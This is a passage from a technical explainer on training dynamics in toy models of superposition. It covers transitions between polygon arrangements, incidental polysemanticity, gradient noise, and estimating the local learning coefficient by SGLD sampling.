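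When the dead column has length 1, the point is a true saddle. Shortening the column doesn't affect the loss while W is zero. If the column shortens by k while W grows to length w in the same direction, H changes by 0.25w² − 0.25wk to second order, which is negative whenever w is smaller than k. The new feature can therefore enter as the dead column shortens, with the loss falling from the start.

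The jump in the four-feature example of the previous section began in much the same way.

### Adding a fifth corner

The transition from 4⁺ to 5 is different because the square has no empty corner. The feature with the positive bias must fit between two existing columns.

Chen and colleagues don't calculate how this begins, but their formula allows it. Start at the 4⁺-gon, give the feature with positive bias b a small column W, and keep everything else fixed. To second order in W, four things change in H:

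- The feature begins to reproduce its own value, which contributes −2‖W‖².
- A slightly active output needs less of a constant guess, which contributes +3b‖W‖².
- The four features of the square interfere with the new feature's output. Their squared overlaps with W add up to 2‖W‖², whatever direction W points in.
- The new feature interferes with the outputs of the square. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and the squares of the positive ones add up to ‖W‖², again in every direction.

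The interference from the square exactly cancels what the feature gains by reproducing its own value. The remaining change is

(1 + 3b)‖W‖²

With six features, b is 1/12 and the change is 1.25‖W‖², so the loss rises in every direction W could take. Gradient descent returns a slightly displaced column to zero.

The same expansion for other starting points shows how the available room disappears. The numbers are coefficients of ‖W‖², with b = 1/12:

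| Starting point | Own value and bias | Interference received | Interference caused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other feature represented | −1.75 | 0 | 0 | −1.75 |
| Three corners filled, W pointing at the gap | −1.75 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 4⁺-gon | −1.75 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5⁺-gon | −1.75 | 3.42 | 0 | 1.67 |

The row with three filled corners covers the case where the fourth corner has no column. It omits the weak push from the previous calculation, which also favours growth. "Interference received" is the measure of crowding from the previous section, the eigenvalue of the frame operator in the direction of W. A new feature grows freely along an axis that has at most one column. Once every direction has an eigenvalue of 2, the feature gains nothing from a small column.

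The 5⁺-gon is even more crowded. The pentagon's negative biases block the interference that a small sixth column would cause, but its five long columns interfere too much with the sixth output. So even a feature with a positive bias can't gradually join the pentagon to form a hexagon, which is consistent with the training runs never ending in hexagons.

The calculation for the 4⁺-gon keeps the rest of the model fixed. In a real run, the neighbouring columns could move apart and their biases could become negative at the same time. A rough estimate suggests that these adjustments make the loss barrier low but don't remove it. The loss has to rise by something like 0.001, peaking when the new column is about a quarter of a unit long, and then drops by 0.035 as the pentagon forms.

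So the fifth feature needs a push of some minimum size. The noise of 0.01 that Chen and colleagues added at the start is much smaller than a quarter of a unit, and they don't identify what moves the column the rest of the way. One possibility in the main example is the preceding transition, from 4⁺⁺⁻ to 4⁺. While the new feature is replacing the dead column, the columns don't add up to zero, and this imbalance pushes on the other feature with a positive bias. But that can't explain the three runs in which the 4⁺-gon was the first plateau.

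A barrier would also help explain why at least 22 of the 30 runs made no transition. But the paper doesn't plot those runs, so we can't tell how many were held at a 4⁺-gon and how many had no positive biases to begin with.

### Which of the plateaus are saddles

In these runs, the model pauses near a series of critical points, each with lower loss than the last, as in saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The broader term "dynamical transition", which doesn't require saddles, fits better because the plateaus are of several kinds.

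Squares with both a dead corner and a positive bias are saddles, or points near saddles where the gradient is very small. Training can escape them without noise by moving downhill, as the theories of learning in stages require.

Squares with no positive biases are minima with flat directions, whether or not they have dead corners. Once a run reaches one, no small change to the parameters lowers the loss, so the run stays at that loss. This happened in the four runs that ended at 4, 4⁻ or 4⁻⁻.

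The pentagon is also of this kind. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss around it is a sum of squares with positive coefficients, so it rises in some directions and stays constant in the rest. At the 5⁺-gon, they find that the loss curves upwards in every direction except rotation, which agrees with the coefficient of 1.67 above. The hexagon is a minimum in the same sense.

The 4⁺-gon is harder to classify. The loss there has no ordinary second derivative, because the square's zero biases and right angles put some ReLU inputs exactly at zero, where the ReLU switches on. The expansion above avoids this problem by counting only positive overlaps, and it shows that no small change to the new feature's weights lowers the loss. If the rough estimate for the other weights is also right, the 4⁺-gon is a shallow minimum, and the transition 4⁺ → 5 requires crossing a low ridge in the loss. Gradient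 flow that started close enough to the 4⁺-gon would then stay there permanently.

That would make it an exception to the earlier account of plateaus. Starting closer to a saddle delays a run's escape but never prevents it. If the square is a shallow minimum, a run with smaller steps and less noise could end there, with a loss about 50 per cent higher than the pentagon's. One way to test this would be to start from the exact 4⁺-gon, displace the sixth column by amounts between 0.01 and 0.5, and follow the full gradient without noise. If the ridge exists, small displacements should decay and large ones should lead to the pentagon.

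## How initial weights and noise decide the final arrangement

In the two-dimensional model, runs on the same kind of data ended in a pentagon, a full square or a square with dead corners, depending largely on which biases started positive. That model had too few dimensions to give each feature its own. The role of chance is easier to see in a model with more than enough dimensions, because a shortage can't then explain why features share them.

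### Two features on one neuron

A neuron here is one of the m numbers in the hidden layer. It is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to one. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. Shi and colleagues point out another: rotating perpendicular columns away from the neuron axes makes neurons polysemantic, although no two features overlap.

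Victor Lecomte and colleagues proposed another explanation in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* and in a longer research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*. Random initial weights can make the same neuron the strongest for two features, and training then strengthens both connections. The researchers call the result incidental polysemanticity because the network doesn't need it to reach a low loss.

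Their model is the toy model with at least as many neurons as features, no biases, and a penalty on hidden activity called L1 regularisation. Each input has one feature active, with value 1. The loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

where ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in column i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, rotating all the columns would leave the loss unchanged, so no neuron would be special. With it, using few neurons is cheaper. A column of length 1 spread evenly over 100 neurons has an absolute sum of 10, while a column on a single neuron has a sum of 1.

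### How one neuron wins

Write Wᵢₖ for the weight between feature i and neuron k. If interference is left out, each nonzero weight changes in size at the rate

d|Wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ

up to a constant factor. Growth is proportional to the weight's size, but the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Weights above the threshold λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow and weights below it shrink.

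The threshold moves during training. The column's length changes slowly, which keeps the threshold close to the sum of the squared weights divided by the sum of their absolute values. For two weights of 0.72 and 0.69, that is 0.705, so the larger weight grows and the smaller one shrinks. In a column with many weights, the smaller ones shrink to zero and the threshold rises, until one weight remains. Lecomte and colleagues calculate that the number of neurons a feature uses falls roughly as 1/(λt)² and reaches one after a time of order 1/λ.

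They also name noise in the neurons as a possible cause, though only some forms of noise would work. Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron has the same distribution after any rotation, so it can't favour the neuron axes.

Interference is weak at first, because random columns in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular. It matters once two columns have concentrated on the same neuron:

- If the two weights have the same sign, the overlap is positive and shrinks both. One or both features lose the neuron.
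- If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, so both features stay.

The remaining pair is a digon along one neuron's axis. It looks the same as the digons that form for lack of space, but here other neurons have no features.

### How many neurons end up shared

The count resembles the birthday problem, which asks how often people in a group share a birthday. Among n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, and opposite signs with probability ½. The expected number of lasting collisions is therefore

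n(n − 1)/(4m) ≈ n²/(4m)

Lecomte and colleagues give this formula. It should overcount shared neurons when m is close to n, because three or more features may then compete for one neuron. With 256 features and 256 neurons, it predicts 64 shared neurons, but only about 40 neurons would start out as the strongest for features of both signs.

Features that lose a neuron make up the difference. Suppose that each neuron has two places, one positive and one negative, and that every displaced feature moves to a random free place. The n features then occupy n of the 2m places at random, and the expected number of neurons with both places taken is

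n(n − 1)/(2(2m − 1))

For 256 features, this gives:

| Neurons | Expected number of shared neurons | Features that share |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% |
| 65,536 | 0.25 | 0.2% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained models with n = 256 features and m neurons, where m ranged from 256 to 4,096. The number of polysemantic neurons was roughly n²/(4m), even in the narrowest models.

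Adding neurons is an inefficient way to prevent these collisions, because reducing the expected number to one takes about n²/4 neurons for n features, or 16,384 neurons for 256 features.

Lecomte and colleagues analysed the competition between neurons without interference, and they acknowledge that they argue only informally about how the two interact. The neuron that starts out strongest for a feature is the most likely to win the competition, but a collision can eliminate it.

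### Telling chance from lack of room

When there are more features than hidden dimensions, the data has more influence on which features share a dimension. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the hidden dimensions as a limited resource divided among the features. Each feature receives between zero and one dimension, and many receive exactly zero or exactly one, depending on their importance to the loss. In an incidental collision, importance doesn't affect which features share, and a different random seed produces different pairs.

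You can't tell from a polysemantic neuron alone which process produced it. Shi and colleagues suggest counting features instead. If a decoder can recover more features than the layer has dimensions, the layer must be using superposition. When there are fewer features than neurons, the sign to look for is that some neurons share features while others are empty. In the model with 256 features and 256 neurons, about 64 neurons carry two features and another 64 carry none.

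Changing the width is a second way to test whether features share a neuron for lack of room or incidentally. Lack of room no longer forces sharing once the number of neurons, m, reaches the number of features, n, but incidental sharing only halves each time m doubles. A remedy that Lecomte and colleagues propose but don't try could serve as a third test. It involves duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training for longer. If each copy takes over one feature, the network didn't need to share.

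They don't settle whether the final network is enough to distinguish the effects of the initial weights from those of noise. In a toy model it often is, because the features are known and can be counted, unlike those of a language model.

A reader of the research report objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together. If they sometimes were, sharing a neuron would be penalized, and the reader expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, perhaps to zero. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters, but expected the race to dominate in most cases because unrelated features rarely occur together.

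A small calculation supports part of each view. Suppose two features share one neuron, and each is active with probability p, with values uniform between 0 and 1. If their columns open by a small angle φ towards an empty neuron, the error from inputs with both features active falls by about p²φ²/6, while the L1 penalty rises by about λpφ/2. For small angles, the penalty rises more than the error falls, so the shared neuron is a local minimum, a point from which every small change raises the loss. The loss falls below its starting value only when the angle exceeds 3λ/p, which is 0.03 radians for λ = 0.001 and p = 0.1.

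Without the penalty, moving the features apart at all lowers the loss, and the shared neuron is a saddle point that training can leave. Bal's control runs fit this. They had room for every feature and no L1 penalty, and their apparent superposition disappeared with longer training. Incidental sharing therefore seems to need something that ties features to particular neurons. Lecomte and colleagues note that L1 regularisation is uncommon in practice, and that other mechanisms, such as nonlinear activation functions, usually give modern networks their special axes.

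### Local minima in models with hidden ReLUs

Elhage and colleagues studied a version of the toy model with a ReLU on the hidden layer as well as on the output. For each small model of this type, they trained 1,000 copies and kept the one with the lowest loss. This is a good way to find the best arrangement, because even if only one run in 200 reaches it, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs will do so is more than 99 per cent. But the resulting pictures show the best run, and a typical run may look quite different.

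Training runs that reach the same loss can produce networks with very different internal structure. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix, then trained a network to recover the features through a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons. On average, eight features were active at once. The layer had twice as many neurons as there were features, so each feature could have its own neuron.

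In one experiment, a neuron counted as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of its total response, the sum of its responses to each feature alone. Changing the learning rate, the size of the training steps, barely affected the final loss but greatly changed the number of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

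Most of the polysemantic neurons responded to most features, so this isn't the pairwise sharing that Lecomte and colleagues describe. But the result shows that a network with enough neurons can reach very different solutions of nearly equal quality.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried to control the outcome by lowering all the initial biases by 1, about eight times the typical input to a neuron. At first no neuron responded, so the gradient was zero. A small weight decay, applied only to the biases, gradually pulled them up towards zero until the neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. Runs at every learning rate then ended with mostly monosemantic neurons and a slightly lower loss.

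The method was less reliable on a harder task, computing the absolute values of features that could be positive or negative. A negative starting bias worked on this task only with a high learning rate or low weight decay. More monosemantic networks also had lower losses here, so the solutions were no longer equally good.

Jermyn and colleagues only weakly believe that the different solutions are separate minima. If a path of constant loss connected the solutions, they would expect the neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off, and they saw little change. But networks can drift very slowly along such a path. A stronger test would be to search for a low-loss path between two trained networks, after renumbering the neurons of one to match the other.

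When some features were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had flattened, because the network was still learning rare features, which hardly affected the loss.

### Why ten seeds can give the same result

In a very large model, by contrast, the random seed seems to matter little. Guo and colleagues repeated several of their settings with 10,000 features, using ten seeds each. The loss and the fraction of features represented varied too little between seeds to show in their plots, so they used a single seed for most of their other results.

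Yet chance must have decided which features the narrow models dropped in these runs. Some features ended with columns of ordinary length and others with columns of almost zero length, although all features were equally frequent and equally important. Every column also started with length 1 and every bias at zero, so only the random starting directions and the random batches could have caused the difference.

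The totals can be stable even when the details are random, because they add up many small, nearly independent outcomes. The model of neurons with two places shows how this works. Suppose that there are as many neurons as features:

| Features | Expected number of shared neurons | Standard deviation between seeds | Relative variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 63% |
| 256 | 64 | 4 | 6% |
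| 10,000 | 2,500 | 25 | 1% |

With four features, one run may have no shared neurons and the next may have two. With 10,000 features, every run has about 2,500 shared neurons, but two runs would usually have no pair of features that shares a neuron in both.

Something similar probably holds for the loss in the large models. When every feature is represented, the loss depends on how large the overlaps are across the layer and hardly at all on which features overlap. Guo and colleagues measured these overlaps in a variant that forces all columns to have equal length, and found that their variance had fallen to its theoretical minimum. This variant's loss almost matches the original's in wide models. In another variant, they fixed the columns in random directions and trained only one shared length and one shared bias. The loss still followed the same trend as the width changed.

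Poor local solutions also increase the error less in these models. The dropped features usually ended with negative biases instead of the small positive bias that would be optimal. In the six-feature polygon model, this raises the error on an unrepresented feature by 14 per cent. With 10,000 features and 50 active at a time, the increase is only about 0.4 per cent.

The ten seeds still don't rule out very different solutions at this size, because all the runs used the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and scale of initial weights. Jermyn and colleagues found different solutions by changing the learning rate and the average bias. These changes affect every neuron in the same direction, so their effects don't average out over thousands of features as random differences between seeds do. Repeating the ten-seed experiment with several learning rates and starting biases would show whether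 the totals depend on these settings.

### What gradient noise changes

A random seed usually controls both the initial weights and the batches, so comparing seeds doesn't separate their effects. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied the batches alone, in networks without a ReLU. They model the noise as random pushes whose strength depends on the current weights. Let s be the strength of a direction in the data and w the amount of it that the network has learned. For two layers and error-free training targets, the variance of the noise along that direction is proportional to

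(η/B)·w²(s − w)²

where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. The noise is almost zero before the network starts to learn the direction, peaks when the direction is half learned, and vanishes once w reaches s. In their experiments, the networks learned the directions in the same order as with ordinary gradient descent, strongest first, but took longer. The plateaus remained.

The formula assumes that the network's directions already match those in the data and that the layers are balanced in size. The qualitative pattern held in experiments that didn't meet these conditions exactly. If the training targets contain random errors, the noise doesn't vanish at the end of training, so the weights keep fluctuating around the solution by an amount that grows with η/B.

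Other studies differ on how much gradient noise matters. Corlouer and colleagues cite a proof that gradient noise leads diagonal linear networks to sparser solutions. They also cite experiments on image networks and transformers in which switching from high to low noise during training led to the same solution as low noise throughout.

Their own result is more about the course of training than its outcome. Without errors in the targets, their networks all end up computing the same map, so noise can't affect which map they learn. The toy model can end in different arrangements, but batch noise often can't move it from one to another. In the two-weight model, with one feature active per input, every example gives w₂ a gradient proportional to w₂, so small steps can shrink or enlarge it but never change its sign. A run that starts with both weights positive therefore stays at a loss of at least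 1, whatever batches it receives.

The same limit applies to an empty neuron in the model by Lecomte and colleagues. If its weights to all features are zero, its error gradient is zero on every example, so batch noise can't start to separate two features that share another neuron. Their proposed remedy adds noise directly to the weights, which avoids this problem.

Noise reaches the new feature at the 4⁺-gon, the square that seemed to need a push of about a quarter of a unit to become a pentagon. Each active corner pushes the new feature's column away from itself, and these pushes cancel only on average. With the batch size and learning rate that Chen and colleagues used, the column should wobble by roughly 0.002 units along each axis. Uneven numbers of examples in a training set of 1,000 inputs would shift it by about 0.01 units. Both movements are far too small to explain the transition,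 unless the barrier is much lower than estimated or the other weights were still moving when the run reached the square.

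## Measuring complexity during training with the local learning coefficient

The loss measures how well an arrangement reconstructs the features, but not how precisely training has to set the weights to achieve it. A pentagon works equally well whether the bias of its left-out feature is −1 or −2, while the hexagon has no such freedom. Chen and colleagues tracked the required precision during training with the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

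### The volume of nearly equal weights

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a minimum w* of the loss and a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in that ball whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, this volume follows

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and the multiplicity m is a whole number. When m = 1, halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the allowed error halves. A low LLC means many nearby weights are almost as good.

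For the loss x², the condition x² < ε holds between −√ε and √ε, a length of 2√ε, so λ = ½. Making the valley steeper, say 100x², shortens this length tenfold but leaves the exponent at ½. For x⁴ the length is 2ε^¼, so λ = ¼. The loss x²y² is zero along both axes, which gives two valleys that cross. Here are the shares of the square from −1 to 1 in which several losses stay below ε:

| Loss | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | λ | Half the rank of the Hessian |
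|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 1 | 1 |
| x² | 10% | 1% | ½ | ½ |
| x²y² | 33% | 5.6% | ½ (m = 2) | 0 |
| x⁴ | 32% | 10% | ¼ | 0 |
| constant | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its rank at a point is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves there. Half the rank equals the local learning coefficient when the loss is quadratic in some directions and constant in the others. But x⁴ and x²y² both have a Hessian of zeros at the origin, so the rank doesn't distinguish them from a constant loss, even though the volume of their low-loss region shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. Older measures of flatness use the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. Lau and colleagues point out that this logarithm is undefined for neural networks, because the determinant is zero wherever there is a flat direction.

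For a product of even powers, a variable raised to the power 2k gives the value 1/(2k), and λ is the smallest of these values. Other losses need a change of variables that turns them into such products. One always exists for analytic losses (those that equal a power series near every point), but finding it is usually very hard.

The LLC measures complexity only in the narrow sense of how tightly a solution constrains the weights of a particular model. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight w between 0 and 1, which outputs w⁸ times the identity function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The LLC is ½ when the identity is the right answer and 1/16 when the table is, although the table takes far longer to describe.

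### Counting directions in the toy model

With six features and two hidden dimensions, the toy model has 12 weights and six biases, or 18 parameters. At the hexagon, the only small change that keeps the loss the same is rotating all the columns together. The loss rises quadratically in the other 17 directions, and each contributes ½ to the LLC, so the LLC is 17/2 = 8.5.

The pentagon has three more free parameters: the left-out feature's bias and the two entries of its column. That leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7.

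If the left-out feature has a positive bias instead, as in the 5⁺-gon, all three freedoms disappear and only the rotation is left, so the LLC returns to 8.5. The 5⁺-gon therefore has the same LLC as the hexagon, although it represents five features rather than six.

Dead corners have the opposite effect. A dead corner's bias can change freely, and so can its column as long as it doesn't disturb the live features. When two neighbouring corners of a square are dead, a quarter of the plane contains no live feature, and the columns of the unrepresented features can point into it without raising the loss. If all six outputs are dead, small changes to the parameters don't affect the loss, so the LLC is 0.

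### The trouble with squares

Squares with live corners are harder to analyze. The standard theory assumes that the loss is analytic, but at these squares it isn't, because it has no ordinary second derivative. For a model with four features, Chen and colleagues found candidate values of 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for the coefficient, depending on the side from which they approached the square. They have no theoretical value for squares in a model with six features.

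The volume definition still works, and it gives an LLC of 5.5 for the four-feature case. The lower candidates come from regions where a slightly negative bias cancels a positive overlap between two columns, so the angle between them seems able to change without raising the loss. But the overlap has to stay smaller than the bias, and the bias itself raises the loss, so the loss grows at least in proportion to the square of the change in angle. Rotation is therefore the only one of the 12 directions in parameter space that leaves the loss unchanged.

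With six features, the same argument gives the square a higher LLC than the pentagon's 7. The square's zero biases don't block small overlaps as the pentagon's negative biases do, so any movement in the columns of the two left-out features raises the loss. Only those features' biases and the rotation are free, which leaves 15 directions that raise the loss and an LLC of 7.5. The 4⁺-gon has one fewer free bias, so its LLC is 8, assuming it is the shallow minimum that the earlier barrier estimate suggested. By this count, the model becomes simpler when it goes from a square to a pentagon.

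### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with many weights. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the weights at random and record how much the loss rises. Write n for the number of training inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start at the weights of interest, w*.
2. Repeatedly move the weights by a small step with three parts: a push down the gradient of the loss, a pull back towards w*, and random noise.
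3. Record the loss along the way, and discard the early part, before it levels off.
4. Subtract the loss at w* from the average recorded loss, and multiply the difference by n/ln n.

The sampler in the second step is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. With step size ε (unrelated to the tolerance above) and restoring strength γ, each move is

Δw = (ε/2)·[−(n/ln n)·∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise of variance ε

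The estimate is then

λ̂ = (n/ln n)·(average of L(w) − L(w*))

The factor n/ln n comes from singular learning theory's free energy formula. A single weight x with loss kx² shows why the method can work. The noise pushes the weight away from the minimum and the gradient pulls it back, until the excess loss averages ½·(ln n)/n. This average doesn't depend on k, because a larger k keeps the weight closer to the minimum but also raises the loss for a given deviation. Multiplying by n/ln n gives an estimate of ½. For a loss of x⁴, the estimate is ¼.

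The logarithm in the volume formula makes the coefficient harder to estimate for x²y². With x and y between −1 and 1, even a perfect sampler gives about 0.36 for n = 1,000 and 0.41 for n = 117,000, while the true value is 0.5. Estimates can therefore be too low where valleys cross, even if the sampler works perfectly.

The theory also restricts sampling to a ball, while the practical version only pulls the sampler back toward the center. Lau and colleagues conjecture that both methods give the same value for suitable γ. Their experiments support this, but they leave the proof to future work.

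### The opposing staircases

To estimate the coefficient during their training runs, Chen and colleagues computed the gradient on the whole training set of 1,000 inputs and used a step size of 0.001, a restoring strength of 1 and 500 sampling steps. They repeated the estimate every 30 passes through the data, or 150 times in a full run, and smoothed the curve over six estimates.

In the main example, which moves from 4⁺⁺⁻ to 4⁺ to the pentagon, the loss falls in two steps, and the estimated local learning coefficient rises at each. The same happened at every transition in the seven other runs. Across the 400 runs that started from more varied weights, plateaus with lower loss tended to have higher estimates. Chen and colleagues conclude that training favours simple solutions early on, even when their loss is high, and later moves towards more complex solutions with lower loss.

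The rises line up with the drops closely enough to show that the two are connected. It's unclear which comes first, because each smoothed point combines estimates spread over about 150 passes through the data.

It is less clear that the height of each step is an LLC. With n = 1,000, the factor n/ln n is about 145, so an estimate of 7 at the pentagon means that the sampled weights have an average loss 0.048 above the pentagon's. Their total loss is about 0.117, which is higher than that of a plain square. The LLC is defined in terms of vanishingly small increases in loss, but here the sampler typically raises the loss enough to undo a whole step of the staircase.

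The sampler moves even further along directions that don't affect the loss. With these settings, the noise moves a free weight by about 0.6 over 500 steps, more than half the length of a column. A dead corner's bias can drift back up until the feature responds again, and the sampler can then move to a better arrangement. If it stayed one square level down the whole time, the estimate would fall by about 7, enough to make many estimates negative.

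Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at plateaus with several dead corners, which they traced to samplers that had fallen to a lower loss level. They couldn't predict which arrangements a run would visit, so they used the same settings throughout and accepted the negative values. They argue that the estimates are still in the right order.

But if the sampler finds a way down from a plateau, the LLC estimate depends on the plateau's surroundings as well as its flatness. By the count above, moving from the 4⁺-gon to the pentagon should lower the LLC from 8 to 7, yet the estimate rises. The barrier next to the 4⁺-gon may explain this. It is only about 0.001 high, far below the typical excess loss, so the sampler can easily cross it and find weights with a lower loss than the square's.

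Most of the observed transitions also start at or near a saddle rather than a minimum. The weights with a loss below L(w*) + ε then include the whole downhill side, whose volume doesn't shrink to zero with ε, so the definition gives no useful exponent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise interprets the estimate as an LLC only near a local minimum. During a jump, when the weights are on a slope, the estimate is even less informative about a fixed arrangement.

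### What happens with tuned settings

Chen and colleagues also sampled directly at the known critical points to get more reliable values. They used 5,000 inputs, a weaker restoring strength of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, with ten separate chains for each point. They discarded a chain if more than 5 per cent of its samples had a lower loss than the critical point, and they chose the step size by hand so that most chains passed.

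| Arrangement | LLC by counting | Estimate (standard deviation) | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, all corners dead | 0 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0000005 |
| 4⁻ | not known | 3.0 (0.35) | 0.000005 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5.3 (0.04) | 0.00001 |
| 4⁺ | 8 | 5.8 (1.53) | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) | 0.00005 |
| 5⁺ | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.27) | 0.00005 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.59) | 0.00005 |

The last three estimates are 6 to 17 per cent above the exact values. That's reasonable agreement, although the estimate for the 5⁺-gon is higher than the one for the hexagon when the two should be equal. The squares are well below the count.

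One possible explanation is the step size, shown in the last column. It grows a hundredfold down the table, in the same order as the estimates, while the number of steps stays the same. With a smaller step size, the sampler spreads out less in the same number of steps, and Lau and colleagues warn that this makes the estimates too low. A rough calculation suggests that this would lower the value for the plain square by one to two units if the averages include the early part of each chain. The neat ordering of the table may therefore be partly due to the sampler's settings. When Lau and colleagues compared image networks, they kept these settings the same within each set of experiments so that the estimates would be comparable.

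The measurements in the training curves use the same settings throughout, but the sampler escapes in some of them, whereas it stays in place for those in the table, where the settings differ from row to row.

Differences between similar squares give the count some support. The first positive bias raises the estimate for a square from 5.3 to 5.8, and a second raises it to 6.2. The count predicts an increase of 0.5 each time, because only the bias stops being free to vary, compared with 1.5 for the pentagon. But the standard deviations are 1 or more, so this is weak evidence.

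### Checking the estimator against known values

The best validation comes from deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for their learning coefficient, which is the lowest LLC among the best solutions. Lau and colleagues compared the formula with estimates for 545 random networks of about 1,000 to 100 million parameters and found close agreement across the whole range. The agreement remained close when they used weights found by training instead of an exact solution.

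They tuned the sampler separately for each range of sizes, and some chains still diverged. To choose the step size, they recommend a diagnostic from an older sampling method that accepts or rejects each step according to its numerical error. The average acceptance rate should be between 0.9 and 0.95. (Their text says to increase the step size when the rate is too low, but a low rate signals too much error, so the advice seems to be printed the wrong way round.)

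Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, turned this comparison into a benchmark for sampling methods. Their version can generate solutions with different LLCs within the same network, so a sampler has to detect differences in flatness as well as in size. The most accurate of the five samplers they tested was a form of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses a sampler of this type.

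Hitchcock and Hoogland also explain why such tests are necessary. Most existing proofs that SGLD samples correctly assume that the gradient grows no faster than the distance from the solution. In deep linear networks it grows faster, so the basic method without batches can diverge. The toy model has the same problem, because its loss grows with the fourth power of the column lengths. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, SGLD still measures the surroundings of a solution well in practice, but theory doesn't yet explain why.

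Exact values for other networks are scarce. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for the LLC at singular solutions of these networks, where an earlier formula doesn't directly apply. We can use an upper bound to detect estimates that are too high, but not estimates that are too low, which are more likely at the squares.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses two losses simple enough to solve by hand, u² and u²v². It adds an unknown constant to the loss and random error to each measurement, but gives the sampler exact gradients, so any effect of measurement error can be separated from that of noisy training batches. The unknown constant matters because the estimator subtracts the loss at w*, and any error in that value is multiplied by n/ln n in the result.

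### How researchers now choose the settings

Settings still vary widely. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 and between 400 and 2,000 steps across five experiments. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the restoring strength must leave the sampler enough room to explore the whole minimum but not enough to reach neighbouring minima. The toy model has low barriers and long flat directions, so there may be no restoring strength that meets both conditions.

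Some researchers also replace the factor n/ln n. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that other values make the sampler behave better. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) fixes the factor at 30 after testing a range of settings. It runs eight chains of 4,000 steps and discards the first 2,500 steps of each, after inspecting how the loss levels off. But a smaller factor lets the sampler reach higher losses. In the six-feature toy model, a factor of 30 would allow an average excess loss of 0.23 at the pentagon, more than three times the pentagon's own loss.

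*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) goes further by setting conditions that an estimate must meet. For each task, it tries 25 combinations of step size and restoring strength, with four chains each. It keeps only the combinations whose chains agree with one another and contain enough independent samples, then picks the one with the least relative variation. It repeats the estimate with about nine times as many steps to check that the value has stopped changing. It flags estimates that fail these checks and doesn't count them as results.

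These checks would probably catch the toy model's short chains, but agreement between chains doesn't prove that they measured the right minimum. Four chains could all slide from a 4⁺-gon into a pentagon and still agree. The exact loss formula for the polygons allows a stricter comparison. A much larger n would keep the sampler closer to the critical point, and a common step size would remove the differences between rows. If the estimate for the plain square then settled near 7.5, the ordering of squares and pentagons in the published table would be wrong.

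## Whether Bayesian phase transitions explain the jumps

In singular learning theory, the LLC helps predict which arrangement a Bayesian learner prefers for a given amount of data. This preference can switch suddenly as the data grows. Chen and colleagues propose that such a switch underlies every jump in training.

### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior, the probabilities before it sees any data. After n inputs, it multiplies the prior probability of each setting w by e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on those inputs, so settings with a high loss lose probability fastest. It then rescales the results to total 1, which gives the posterior.

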